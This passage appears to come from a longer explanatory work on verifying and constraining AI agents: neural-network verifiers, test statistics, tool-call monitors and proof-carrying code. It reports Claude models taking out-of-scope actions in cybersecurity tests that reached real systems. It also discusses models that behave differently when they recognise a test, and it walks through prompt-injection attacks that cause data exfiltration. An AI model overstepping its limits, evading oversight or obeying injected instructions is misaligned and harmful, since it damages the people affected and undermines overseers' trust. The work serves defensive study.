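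Exact verification is NP-hard for networks built from units like these, so no known method is fast on all of them. At worst, the number of cases to check doubles with every unit that could be either on or off. Verifiers are still usable because good bounds often rule out most cases early.

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 25 sets of problems and ranks seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. A false proof is worse than no proof, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but awards only 10 for a right one.

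The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its verification problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two small vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models and have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

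Even a small language model has some 50,000 times as many parameters as those transformers. The images in a small region around a given image look the same to a person, but nearly identical texts can require opposite actions, as "hold the truck" and "don't hold the truck" do. Two messages with the same meaning may also have no words in common. The output is harder to describe too. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*, existing verifiers deal with networks that give one fixed output for each input. A language model produces probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

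### Searching through possible responses

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, bounds the probability that a model's response to one given prompt violates a property. It doesn't try to cover a region of inputs. A separate program, the checker, determines whether a complete response is acceptable, and it must always return the same result for the same text.

The possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. One run of the model on a partial response gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model writes that text.

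BEAVER keeps track of the tree's current endpoints, called the frontier. Some are complete responses that the checker has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The total probability of the rejected responses is a lower bound on the probability of a violation. Adding the probability of the unresolved endpoints gives an upper bound, since all of them might lead to violations. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved endpoint and checks it if it is complete or extends it if it isn't. It stops when no unresolved endpoint has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

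Suppose a rival has offered more for the truck, and the delivery agent must answer in exactly two tokens. The first is "send" with probability 0.80, "hold" with 0.18 and "ask" with 0.02. After "send", the model writes "Thursday" 95 per cent of the time and "Friday" otherwise. After "hold", it writes "truck" two times in three and "invoice" otherwise. The checker rejects "send Friday" and "hold truck". With a tolerance of 0.03, the search runs as follows:

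| Step | Probability | Lower bound on a violation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the empty response | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Extend "send" | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Accept "send Thursday" | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Extend "hold" | 0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Reject "hold truck" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Accept "hold invoice" | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Reject "send Friday" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The search stops after three runs of the network, with only "ask" unresolved. The chance that the agent breaks its promise in reply to this prompt is between 16 and 18 per cent. These bounds are certain, given the model's probabilities and the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no method that starts from an empty tree and extends one endpoint per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs than taking the most probable endpoint first.

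The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The first tested whether a model would reveal email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of the failed company's messages. In the second, a model completed code, which a checker scanned for known security flaws. In the third, it continued a text, which a classifier scored for toxicity. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two. Each task had 300 prompts, which placed a request among instructions designed to provoke a violation.

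BEAVER classed a prompt as risky if it could show that the chance of a violation was above 10 per cent, and as safe if it could show that the chance was 10 per cent or less. The table gives the number of prompts in each class.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
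| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The buyer with the production line needed a limit of 10 per cent, since it could rely on the supplier only if *p* was at least 0.9. By that standard, BEAVER certified about one prompt in seven as safe on each of these two tasks. The prompts were hostile, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary requests. Almost half of the code prompts remained undecided. A model's results on one task also did not reliably predict its results on the other, as Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but about as many as the other models for code.

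Each prompt took about two minutes. The researchers compared BEAVER with a method that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the computation. Both methods aim for certainty, but a buyer willing to accept a small chance of error can often get an answer from a few dozen ordinary samples.

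*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses a model's internal features to find the branches most likely to end in harmful text. The method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, even when that probability is extremely small. A buyer could use this bound to show that a supplier's promise is unreliable, but would need an upper bound on violations to show that the promise is good.

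### What the certificate covers

BEAVER's result holds for one set of weights, one prompt, one way of sampling tokens and one maximum length. The delivery agent's prompt on Wednesday night will include messages that nobody has written yet, so the buyer can't have it checked on Monday. A program must also be able to test the property. It can test whether a response contains the command that dispatches the truck. For a vaguer property, such as whether a substitute part is good enough, the certificate covers only how the checker classifies the response. In the toxicity task, for instance, the bounds concern text that a particular classifier scores as toxic.

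Length is an even greater obstacle, because language model agents often write thousands of tokens before they act. If a model's most likely next token always has a probability of 99 per cent, its most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 72 per cent. At 1,000 tokens, the probability falls to about 0.004 per cent, far below the tolerance of 0.1 per cent used for the code and toxicity tasks. BEAVER would stop before it had completed a single response, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1 unless the checker could reject a response partway through.

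One way round this is to let the model finish its reasoning and then bound only the short answer that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues did so for two reasoning models, sampling 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task. In the code task, they looked at reasoning that contained a draft with no detectable flaw. In 22 per cent of those cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw. A buyer who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk. But the bound can be computed only just before the answer, which is too late for a buyer who had to cancel the backup order on Tuesday.

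BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for each next token. The buyer can repeat the calculation if the weights are public, but if they are private, only the developer can run it and the buyer has to trust the developer's result. In either case, the buyer must separately establish that the supplier is running the same weights that were checked.

To estimate how common risky prompts were in a much larger set, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts from it at random and counted how many BEAVER classed as risky. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts that count into a range for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. For every model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the email set were risky, with 95 per cent confidence. For code, the share was at least 27 per cent for every model and at least 46 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The statistical uncertainty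 comes only from generalizing from 300 prompts to the whole set, because the bound on each prompt is certain.

### What a clean test record is worth

The same statistics apply to ordinary testing, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Suppose a tester gives the delivery agent *n* orders, drawn independently from the same source as real orders, and the agent delivers every time. If its true failure rate were *r*, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

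*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The buyer in the original trust game needs the failure rate to be no higher than one half, and five clean trials are enough to show that. The buyer with the production line needs 29 clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent.

A failure rate that is acceptable for one delivery may be too high for an agent that makes the same kind of promise many times. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To show that this chance is below 5 per cent, a tester would need about 58,000 trials without a failure. If one failure would be ruinous, testing at this scale may cost more than the deal is worth.

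The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed a failure when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems. It found three cases, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a group of records containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

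A supplier can also abuse a valid formula by running many batches of trials and publishing only the best. An agent that fails once in 1,000 orders has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the supplier runs 14 such batches, it is more likely than not that at least one will have no failures. The buyer should therefore run the trials itself or agree on them with the supplier in advance.

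### When somebody else chooses the inputs

An average failure rate is useful only if real inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose an agent is told to pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and one in every 10,000 possible messages from the seller reliably persuades it to go higher. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen messages has a 74 per cent chance of including none of these messages. The tester would then report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, which would be correct for random messages. But the seller chooses what to write, and if they can try many messages and find one that works, the agent's failure rate in that sale becomes 100 per cent.

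This is why a statistical bound stops applying when the counterparty, or anyone else with something to gain, controls what the agent reads. A larger random test does not fix the problem, because what matters then is the worst input an opponent can find. Testers can search for bad inputs themselves, but failing to find one does not show that an opponent would also fail.

A change of setting can greatly change a model's failure rate, even without a hostile opponent. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs, about 21 per cent, the model took actions outside the scope of the test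 that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's scan of 481 million records found four serious cases. The two counts can't be compared as rates, because they cover different kinds of behaviour and most of the scanned records probably gave a model no opportunity to do similar harm. But a supplier could make a model look almost perfect by including millions of tests that gave it no opportunity to misbehave.

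### When the model behaves differently under test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In that case, 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate on tests but not on real orders. Test orders may have round numbers, invented company names or no earlier correspondence, and training may have taught the model to be more careful when it sees such things, so it could behave differently without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also warns of harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected.

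The four break-ins show that a model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the system to the open internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation therefore affected real companies.

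The best remedy is to make testing part of real use. A buyer can place some orders that it can tolerate losing, and send them through the same channel and in the same form as its others. The supplier's agent then can't tell them apart, and the buyer can count failures across all its orders. The resulting bound holds for future orders only while the weights, instructions and kind of orders stay the same. It doesn't cover a rare, very large order, because the agent has more to gain by breaking its promise and the buyer has few earlier cases to count.

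A deceptive trainer is harder to guard against because, in theory, they could give a model behaviour that no efficient test would reveal, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

### What outside reviewers can conclude

For the most capable models, outsiders mostly have to judge evidence that the developer has collected. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue things their developer does not want) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. The reviewers called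 Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An argument from limited ability is of little use to a buyer, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe may still be able to leave a truck in the depot. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on it in part a year earlier.

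The October review was fairly light and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A counterparty that reads only what a developer publishes may therefore trust the developer's monitoring too much.

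Giving a reviewer more access to a developer's private data helps the reviewer more than it helps other readers. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers. In a related review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can see that METR partly disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't fully check who was right.

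These reviews are still much better evidence than a supplier's description of its own agent, but they are expert judgements about a broad kind of danger, and none gives the probability that an agent will keep a particular promise.

### Smaller models and better explanations

Interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, may make proofs about learned behaviour more useful. In the tiny network with two hidden units, someone who noticed that the units are never both positive could tell, without searching through cases, that the network computes the absolute value of *x* and so that *y* cannot exceed 1. If researchers could explain parts of a larger network in the same way, they could turn the explanation into a short proof and have a computer check it. A mistaken explanation would do no harm, because the proof would fail the check.

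Such a proof is difficult because it has to account for everything the network does. Even an explanation that covers 99 per cent of a model's behaviour can miss a message that makes the agent break its promise. For a large language model, the unexplained part may make the bound useless.

Suppliers don't need to prove anything about a large model if a small one can make the decision. The VNN-COMP problems include an aircraft collision-avoidance network with about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs. Other networks in the set predict how much life is left in an aircraft component, and the properties to prove about them resemble terms a contract might contain. Some require the prediction to stay within a given range as long as the sensor readings stay within theirs, and others require it to move in the right direction when a reading changes. A supplier could use a small pricing network and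 prove that a larger order never raises the price per part. The buyer could check that proof without knowing how the supplier had trained the network.

The cancellation decision is a harder case. VNN-COMP also has a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which is small enough to verify, but its input is a list of 30 numbers. Another system has to turn the sentence into those numbers, and a proof about the classifier doesn't cover that step. The supplier could avoid this problem by having the buyer cancel with a button or a fixed code, so no network would have to interpret the message. Where the agent needs a large model's judgement, it is usually easier to limit what the agent can do than to prove what the model will write.

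## Fixed rules on an agent's tool calls

A principal can restrict an agent's tools without changing the model. A purchasing agent can request a payment of 900 euros, but no money moves until the host software carries out the call to the payment tool. If a separate program first checks every such call and blocks any payment above 500 euros, the limit holds whatever the model's weights, instructions or memory contain.

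Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor, a design that goes back to James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor intercepts it and checks it against a rule set, a machine-readable list of the actions the agent may take. The monitor then either runs the call or refuses it, usually with an error message so that the agent can try something else.

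### Two conditions

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE and names two conditions its guarantee depends on. The first is complete mediation, which means every action the rules cover must pass through the monitor before it takes effect. The second is faithful observation, which means the facts the monitor receives must correctly describe the action and whatever led up to it.

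Both conditions are easy to break. FORGE intercepts calls made through several common agent frameworks and web libraries, but code that opens a raw network connection escapes it. Encryption limits observation, because a monitor in the operating system can see which server an agent contacts but not whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. A payment of 495 euros may also cost 505 if the bank adds a fee that wasn't in the call.

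### Forbidding an act and ensuring one

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run and stopping it. According to the summary in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin and colleagues, 2012), the policy must be a safety property, meaning roughly that nothing bad ever happens, and the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the system has complied. "Never pay more than 500 euros in total" qualifies because any violation includes a first payment that takes the total over the limit, and the mechanism can refuse that payment.

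"The supplier will eventually deliver" does not qualify, because the truck may still come however long the buyer has waited, so the promise never definitely fails. "Deliver by Friday" fails at midnight on Friday if nothing has been delivered, but the monitor can't prevent this by refusing a call, because the failure consists of a call that the agent never made.

Many of the promises a counterparty cares about are promises to act, such as to make a delivery, reply or send a reminder. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes rules in which an event such as a refund request creates an obligation while the agent is running. A monitor that can only refuse calls could block all other business until the agent pays the refund, but it couldn't make an idle agent pay.

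There are two partial remedies. A more powerful monitor could take actions itself, such as dispatching the truck at seven if the agent hasn't. This works only when the act is simple enough to program in advance. The supplier can also forbid the actions that make breaking the promise profitable. If the monitor blocks the agent from sending the truck to anyone else before Thursday evening, even a higher bidder, the supplier has little reason to leave it idle. The agent could still forget the delivery.

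### Rules on single calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest rules of the four designs described here. Each rule allows or forbids a single tool under conditions on its arguments. A rule for the purchasing agent might be "allow *pay* when *amount* ≤ 500 and *recipient* = supplier". Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Because different tasks need different permissions, Progent has a language model write the first rule set from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. A malicious email might cause the model to add permission to forward the whole inbox. To limit this risk, Progent compares the old and new rule sets with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions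 can all hold at once. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, and any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, the user approved every requested expansion. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped all of them.

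### Limits that count earlier calls

A rule that checks each call separately can permit a series of calls that is harmful as a whole. With a limit of 500 euros per payment, an agent can make ten payments of 450 euros and spend 4,500. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a running total.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, include such totals in a formal contract. Their example is an agent that looks for security flaws in a client's website. The client's letter limits it to the subdomains of example.com, to two kinds of web request that only retrieve information, and to 10,000 requests in all. The agent may not touch local files or start other programs, and its reports may go only to the client's dashboard. The contract turns this into five checks on each proposed action:

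1. The target is within the agreed scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of action.
3. No prohibition applies to it.
4. The action keeps every running total within its limit.
5. Any declared transfer of data goes to an approved destination.

If a page on example.com redirects the agent to example-corp.com, the monitor blocks the next request because the new address fails the first check. It also blocks the request if hidden text on a page leads the agent to try to send its findings to an attacker.

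The main theorem is that the series of actions the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, whatever finite series the agent proposes. The proof is by induction. An empty series breaks no rule, and the monitor adds an action only if it passes all five checks. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The theorem makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

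It assumes complete mediation and correct reading of events, and Lean can't confirm that either holds in a real installation. The contract also doesn't check the content of permitted messages, so an agent could hide a secret inside an allowed request. David and colleagues report no measurements of how well the design works in practice.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, let a solver make the decision. The agent has to put each request into a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into logic. The solver then looks for a way to make three things true together: the current state, the requested action and the safety rules. Suppose the agent has spent 450 euros and wants to pay 60 more. The conditions are

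*spent* = 450, *amount* = 60, *spent* + *amount* ≤ 500.

They contradict one another, so the monitor refuses the payment.

This test is safe only if the state and the request fix every value that matters. Suppose the agent asks to pay 45 euros and the bank will add a fee of up to 10 euros, which the monitor doesn't yet know. The solver can satisfy all the conditions by assuming a fee of 3 euros, and the payment goes through. If the fee turns out to be 8 euros, the total is 503 euros, which is over the limit. A stricter monitor would refuse the payment if any possible fee would push the total over the limit. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the translated request captures everything the action will do.

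Wu and colleagues tested the monitor on attempts to get round a transfer limit, including splitting a large transfer into small ones. No attack succeeded, the monitor blocked no legitimate transfer, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a second scenario, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to move data out of a company's internal network and then gave up. They present these cases as illustrations of the mechanism, so these results are weak evidence of how often it would fail in wider use.

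### Rules on where information came from

A running total doesn't help when the harm lies in a combination of different actions. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary to them. The agent then does the following:

1. It reads the document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
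2. It reads a confidential company file.
3. It emails the outside address.

The agent's normal work may require all three kinds of action, so banning any of them outright would make it less useful. In plain language, the rule it needs is "do not send a message outside the company if untrusted material influenced it and it carries confidential data". FORGE expresses such rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. With simplified names, the rule becomes:

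```
Deny(a)      :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).

Untrusted(x) :- FromOutsider(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x)    :- FromSecretFile(x).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line has one term for each condition in the plain-language rule. The other lines spread the labels, so that anything that depends directly or indirectly on untrusted material is also untrusted. The label for secrets spreads in the same way. FORGE records which messages and results may have influenced each event. The email depends on both the vendor's document and the confidential file, so it receives both labels and the monitor blocks it.

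Palumbo and colleagues ran this attack five times on a GPT-4.1-mini agent whose only protection was an instruction not to leak data. It sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With the Datalog rules in force, the agent never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task in all five trials.

The protection had a major drawback on AgentDojo. The table gives average percentages for a GPT-4o agent. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

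| Further defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| FORGE, rules on each action and its arguments | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

The strict rules block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and most useful tasks involve reading such content. The more detailed rules check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. They recover much of the lost usefulness but still reduce it by 21 percentage points when there is no attack. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

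The median check took less than a millisecond in a separate customer-service test. But on AgentDojo, average running time rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the detailed rules and 10.2 with the strict ones, partly because agents try again after a refusal.

These figures don't show whether FORGE or Progent is safer. Both teams ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time in one study and 39.9 per cent in the other, so the test conditions must have differed.

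### Who may loosen the rules

These systems mainly protect a principal from its own agent and from outside attackers. Progent's design assumes that the user is honest. In a commitment, the principal itself may want to break the rules, and a supplier that runs its own monitor can change the rules or switch the monitor off.

Progent's way of handling changes suggests a solution in which the supplier could tighten the rules at any time but would need the buyer's approval for any change that allowed new actions. Tightening the rules without approval is safe because, as David and colleagues proved, a series of actions that satisfies a narrower contract also satisfies the wider one, provided that both count costs and data transfers in the same way. The buyer would still need evidence that the agreed monitor is the one running.

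### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

Some requirements, such as keeping a professional tone throughout a long conversation, can't be enforced just by permitting or refusing tool calls. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines conditions for starting, conditions that must hold throughout, limits on the agent's authority, and steps for recovering from a lapse. It separates hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly.

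An agent satisfies a contract with parameters *p*, *δ* and *k* if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least *p*. It must break no hard constraint during the whole session, and whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − *δ*, that share must recover within *k* steps. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, and the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action.

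A *p* of 0.88 would not be enough for the buyer with the production line, who needs at least 0.9. Because *p* covers a whole session, it can be much lower than the compliance rate on single turns. Like any test result, but unlike a monitor's guarantee, *p* holds only for sessions that resemble the tested ones.

Probabilities are harder to combine when several agents work together. The first paper multiplied the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks, each handed from one agent to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the cases where at least one did. Their failures were less correlated when the second agent ran on a different model, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

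Suppose a supplier has a second agent check the first, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 per cent of cases. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail in about 9.5 per cent of cases, so the second agent would add almost no protection.

### Whether the rules secure the outcome

A monitor can enforce every rule perfectly and still not achieve what the rules were meant to achieve, because, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, enforcement can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. In their example, it is easy to state that a self-driving car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which braking, steering or accelerating could cause a crash. They propose that the agent instead prove, for each action, that the agreed conditions will still hold.

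Even ordinary instructions contain gaps. David and colleagues point out that "all subdomains of example.com" leaves open whether the agent may test a subdomain that another company hosts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, notes that writing rules by hand is still error-prone. Having a model translate instructions into rules doesn't remove the problem, because the model may omit or distort a condition. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a formal rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text.

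The best reply is that many agreements cover the same few operations, such as payments, bookings and access to documents. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that people can review templates for these once and reuse them. Palumbo and colleagues provide some evidence that narrow domains are manageable. They translated an airline's and a shop's customer-service policies, each hundreds of lines long, into Datalog and tested three leading models on simulated customers. With the monitor, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. Most of the airline gain came from tasks in which the monitor blocked a tool call, because the error message gave the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

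Almost one in five airline attempts still failed. The rules stopped many wrong actions, but the agent still had to find the right one. Similarly, a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers are easy to write and check, but they don't stop a seller on the list from tricking a purchasing agent into choosing its product over a better one.

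## Proofs attached to code and to actions

The parties can write down conditions that must always hold, such as a spending limit, and require whoever wants to act to prove that the action won't violate them. They then don't need rules that foresee every harmful tool call. The other side only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. Researchers first divided the work this way in the 1990s, when an untrusted programmer had to supply a proof about a piece of code.

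### Code that arrives with a proof

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can reach all of a machine's memory. Some programs run much faster inside it, but a faulty or malicious one could damage everything else on the machine. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a kernel can safely run such code even if a stranger wrote it:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which defines the operations that count as safe and what the code may assume when it starts.
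2. The sender derives a logical statement from the code. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy. The sender proves it and delivers the code with the proof.
3. The receiver derives the statement again from the code it received.
4. A small program, the checker, tests whether the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the code can run any number of times without further checks.

The receiver doesn't need to know who the sender is. If someone alters the code in transit, the receiver will almost certainly derive a different statement, which the old proof won't prove. If the proof is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy. The receiver has to trust only its own policy, the procedure that derives the statement, and the checker. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the checker was about five pages of C.

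### Turning code into a statement

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each running program. An entry has two words of memory, a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. If *t* is the address of the tag, the code may assume three things when it starts:

- *t* is readable;
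- *t* + 8 is readable;
- if the tag is not zero, *t* + 8 is writable.

Suppose a program should add 1 to its data whenever the policy allows it. Slightly simplified, the code is:

1. Load the tag from *t*.
2. Load the data from *t* + 8.
3. Add 1 to the data.
4. If the tag is zero, skip to step 6.
5. Store the result at *t* + 8.
6. Return.

Software derives the statement by going through the code backwards and working out what must hold before each instruction for the rest to be safe. Step 6 needs nothing, and step 5 needs *t* + 8 to be writable. Step 4 allows the store only if the tag is not zero, so *t* + 8 needs to be writable only in that case. Step 3 does not access memory. Steps 2 and 1 need *t* + 8 and *t* to be readable. The full statement is that the starting assumptions imply all these conditions for every address *t* and all possible memory contents.

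Here the conditions are the same as the assumptions, so the proof is trivial. Without step 4, the code would need *t* + 8 to be writable whatever the tag was. That does not follow from the assumptions, so no proof would exist. Necula and Lee's actual code is harder to follow because they reordered the instructions and reused registers for speed. Its proof also needs some facts about 64-bit arithmetic, but the checker accepted the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

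A loop is harder, because the software can't work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. The sender therefore adds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every pass. The proof must show that the invariant holds on the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends. Necula used this method for a function that adds up the numbers in a list.

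### Checking packet filters

Necula and Lee measured the method on packet filters. A packet filter is a small program that examines each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether an application should receive it. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also had to leave reserved registers alone and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. They wrote four filters (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols):

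| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Their proof-finding software took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, once they had given it some facts about arithmetic. Checking a proof was therefore at least 2,000 times faster than finding one.

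After that one check, the filters ran at full speed. The operating system's usual method, which interprets a filter and tests each step as it runs, was about ten times slower. Compared with that method, the TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking the proof after about 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the recorded network. A third method inserts safety tests into the code itself. The filters with proofs ran about 25 per cent faster than filters with these tests, so making up the checking time took 28,000 packets.

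The policy did not cover which packets a filter should accept, so a filter that rejected every packet would also have passed.

### Why a model's weights are different

The longest of these filters has 47 instructions, and the policy is a few short rules about memory, jumps and registers. A language model is far larger, and what people want from it is much harder to specify. A supplier could perhaps prove that the software running its model stays within its own memory. But the purchasing agent needs to know whether the truck will leave on Thursday, and that depends on the model's weights.

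Nobody has a short formal statement of good behaviour for an agent that reads free text. Even "keep your promises unless the buyer releases you" would need exact definitions of a promise, keeping it and a release. If somebody did write such a statement, verifying it for a model with billions of parameters would mean proving a formula far beyond the reach of any known method. Even the small transformers in the verification competition were hard to verify. The statement might also be false, because it would have to hold for every message, and a single message that makes the model misbehave would refute it.

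*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore verifies the ordinary computations around a language model but not the model itself. The same idea works for an agent's actions. A hotel booking has few inputs and a limited range of effects, so verifying it is much more like verifying a packet filter than verifying a neural network.

### A proof for every tool call

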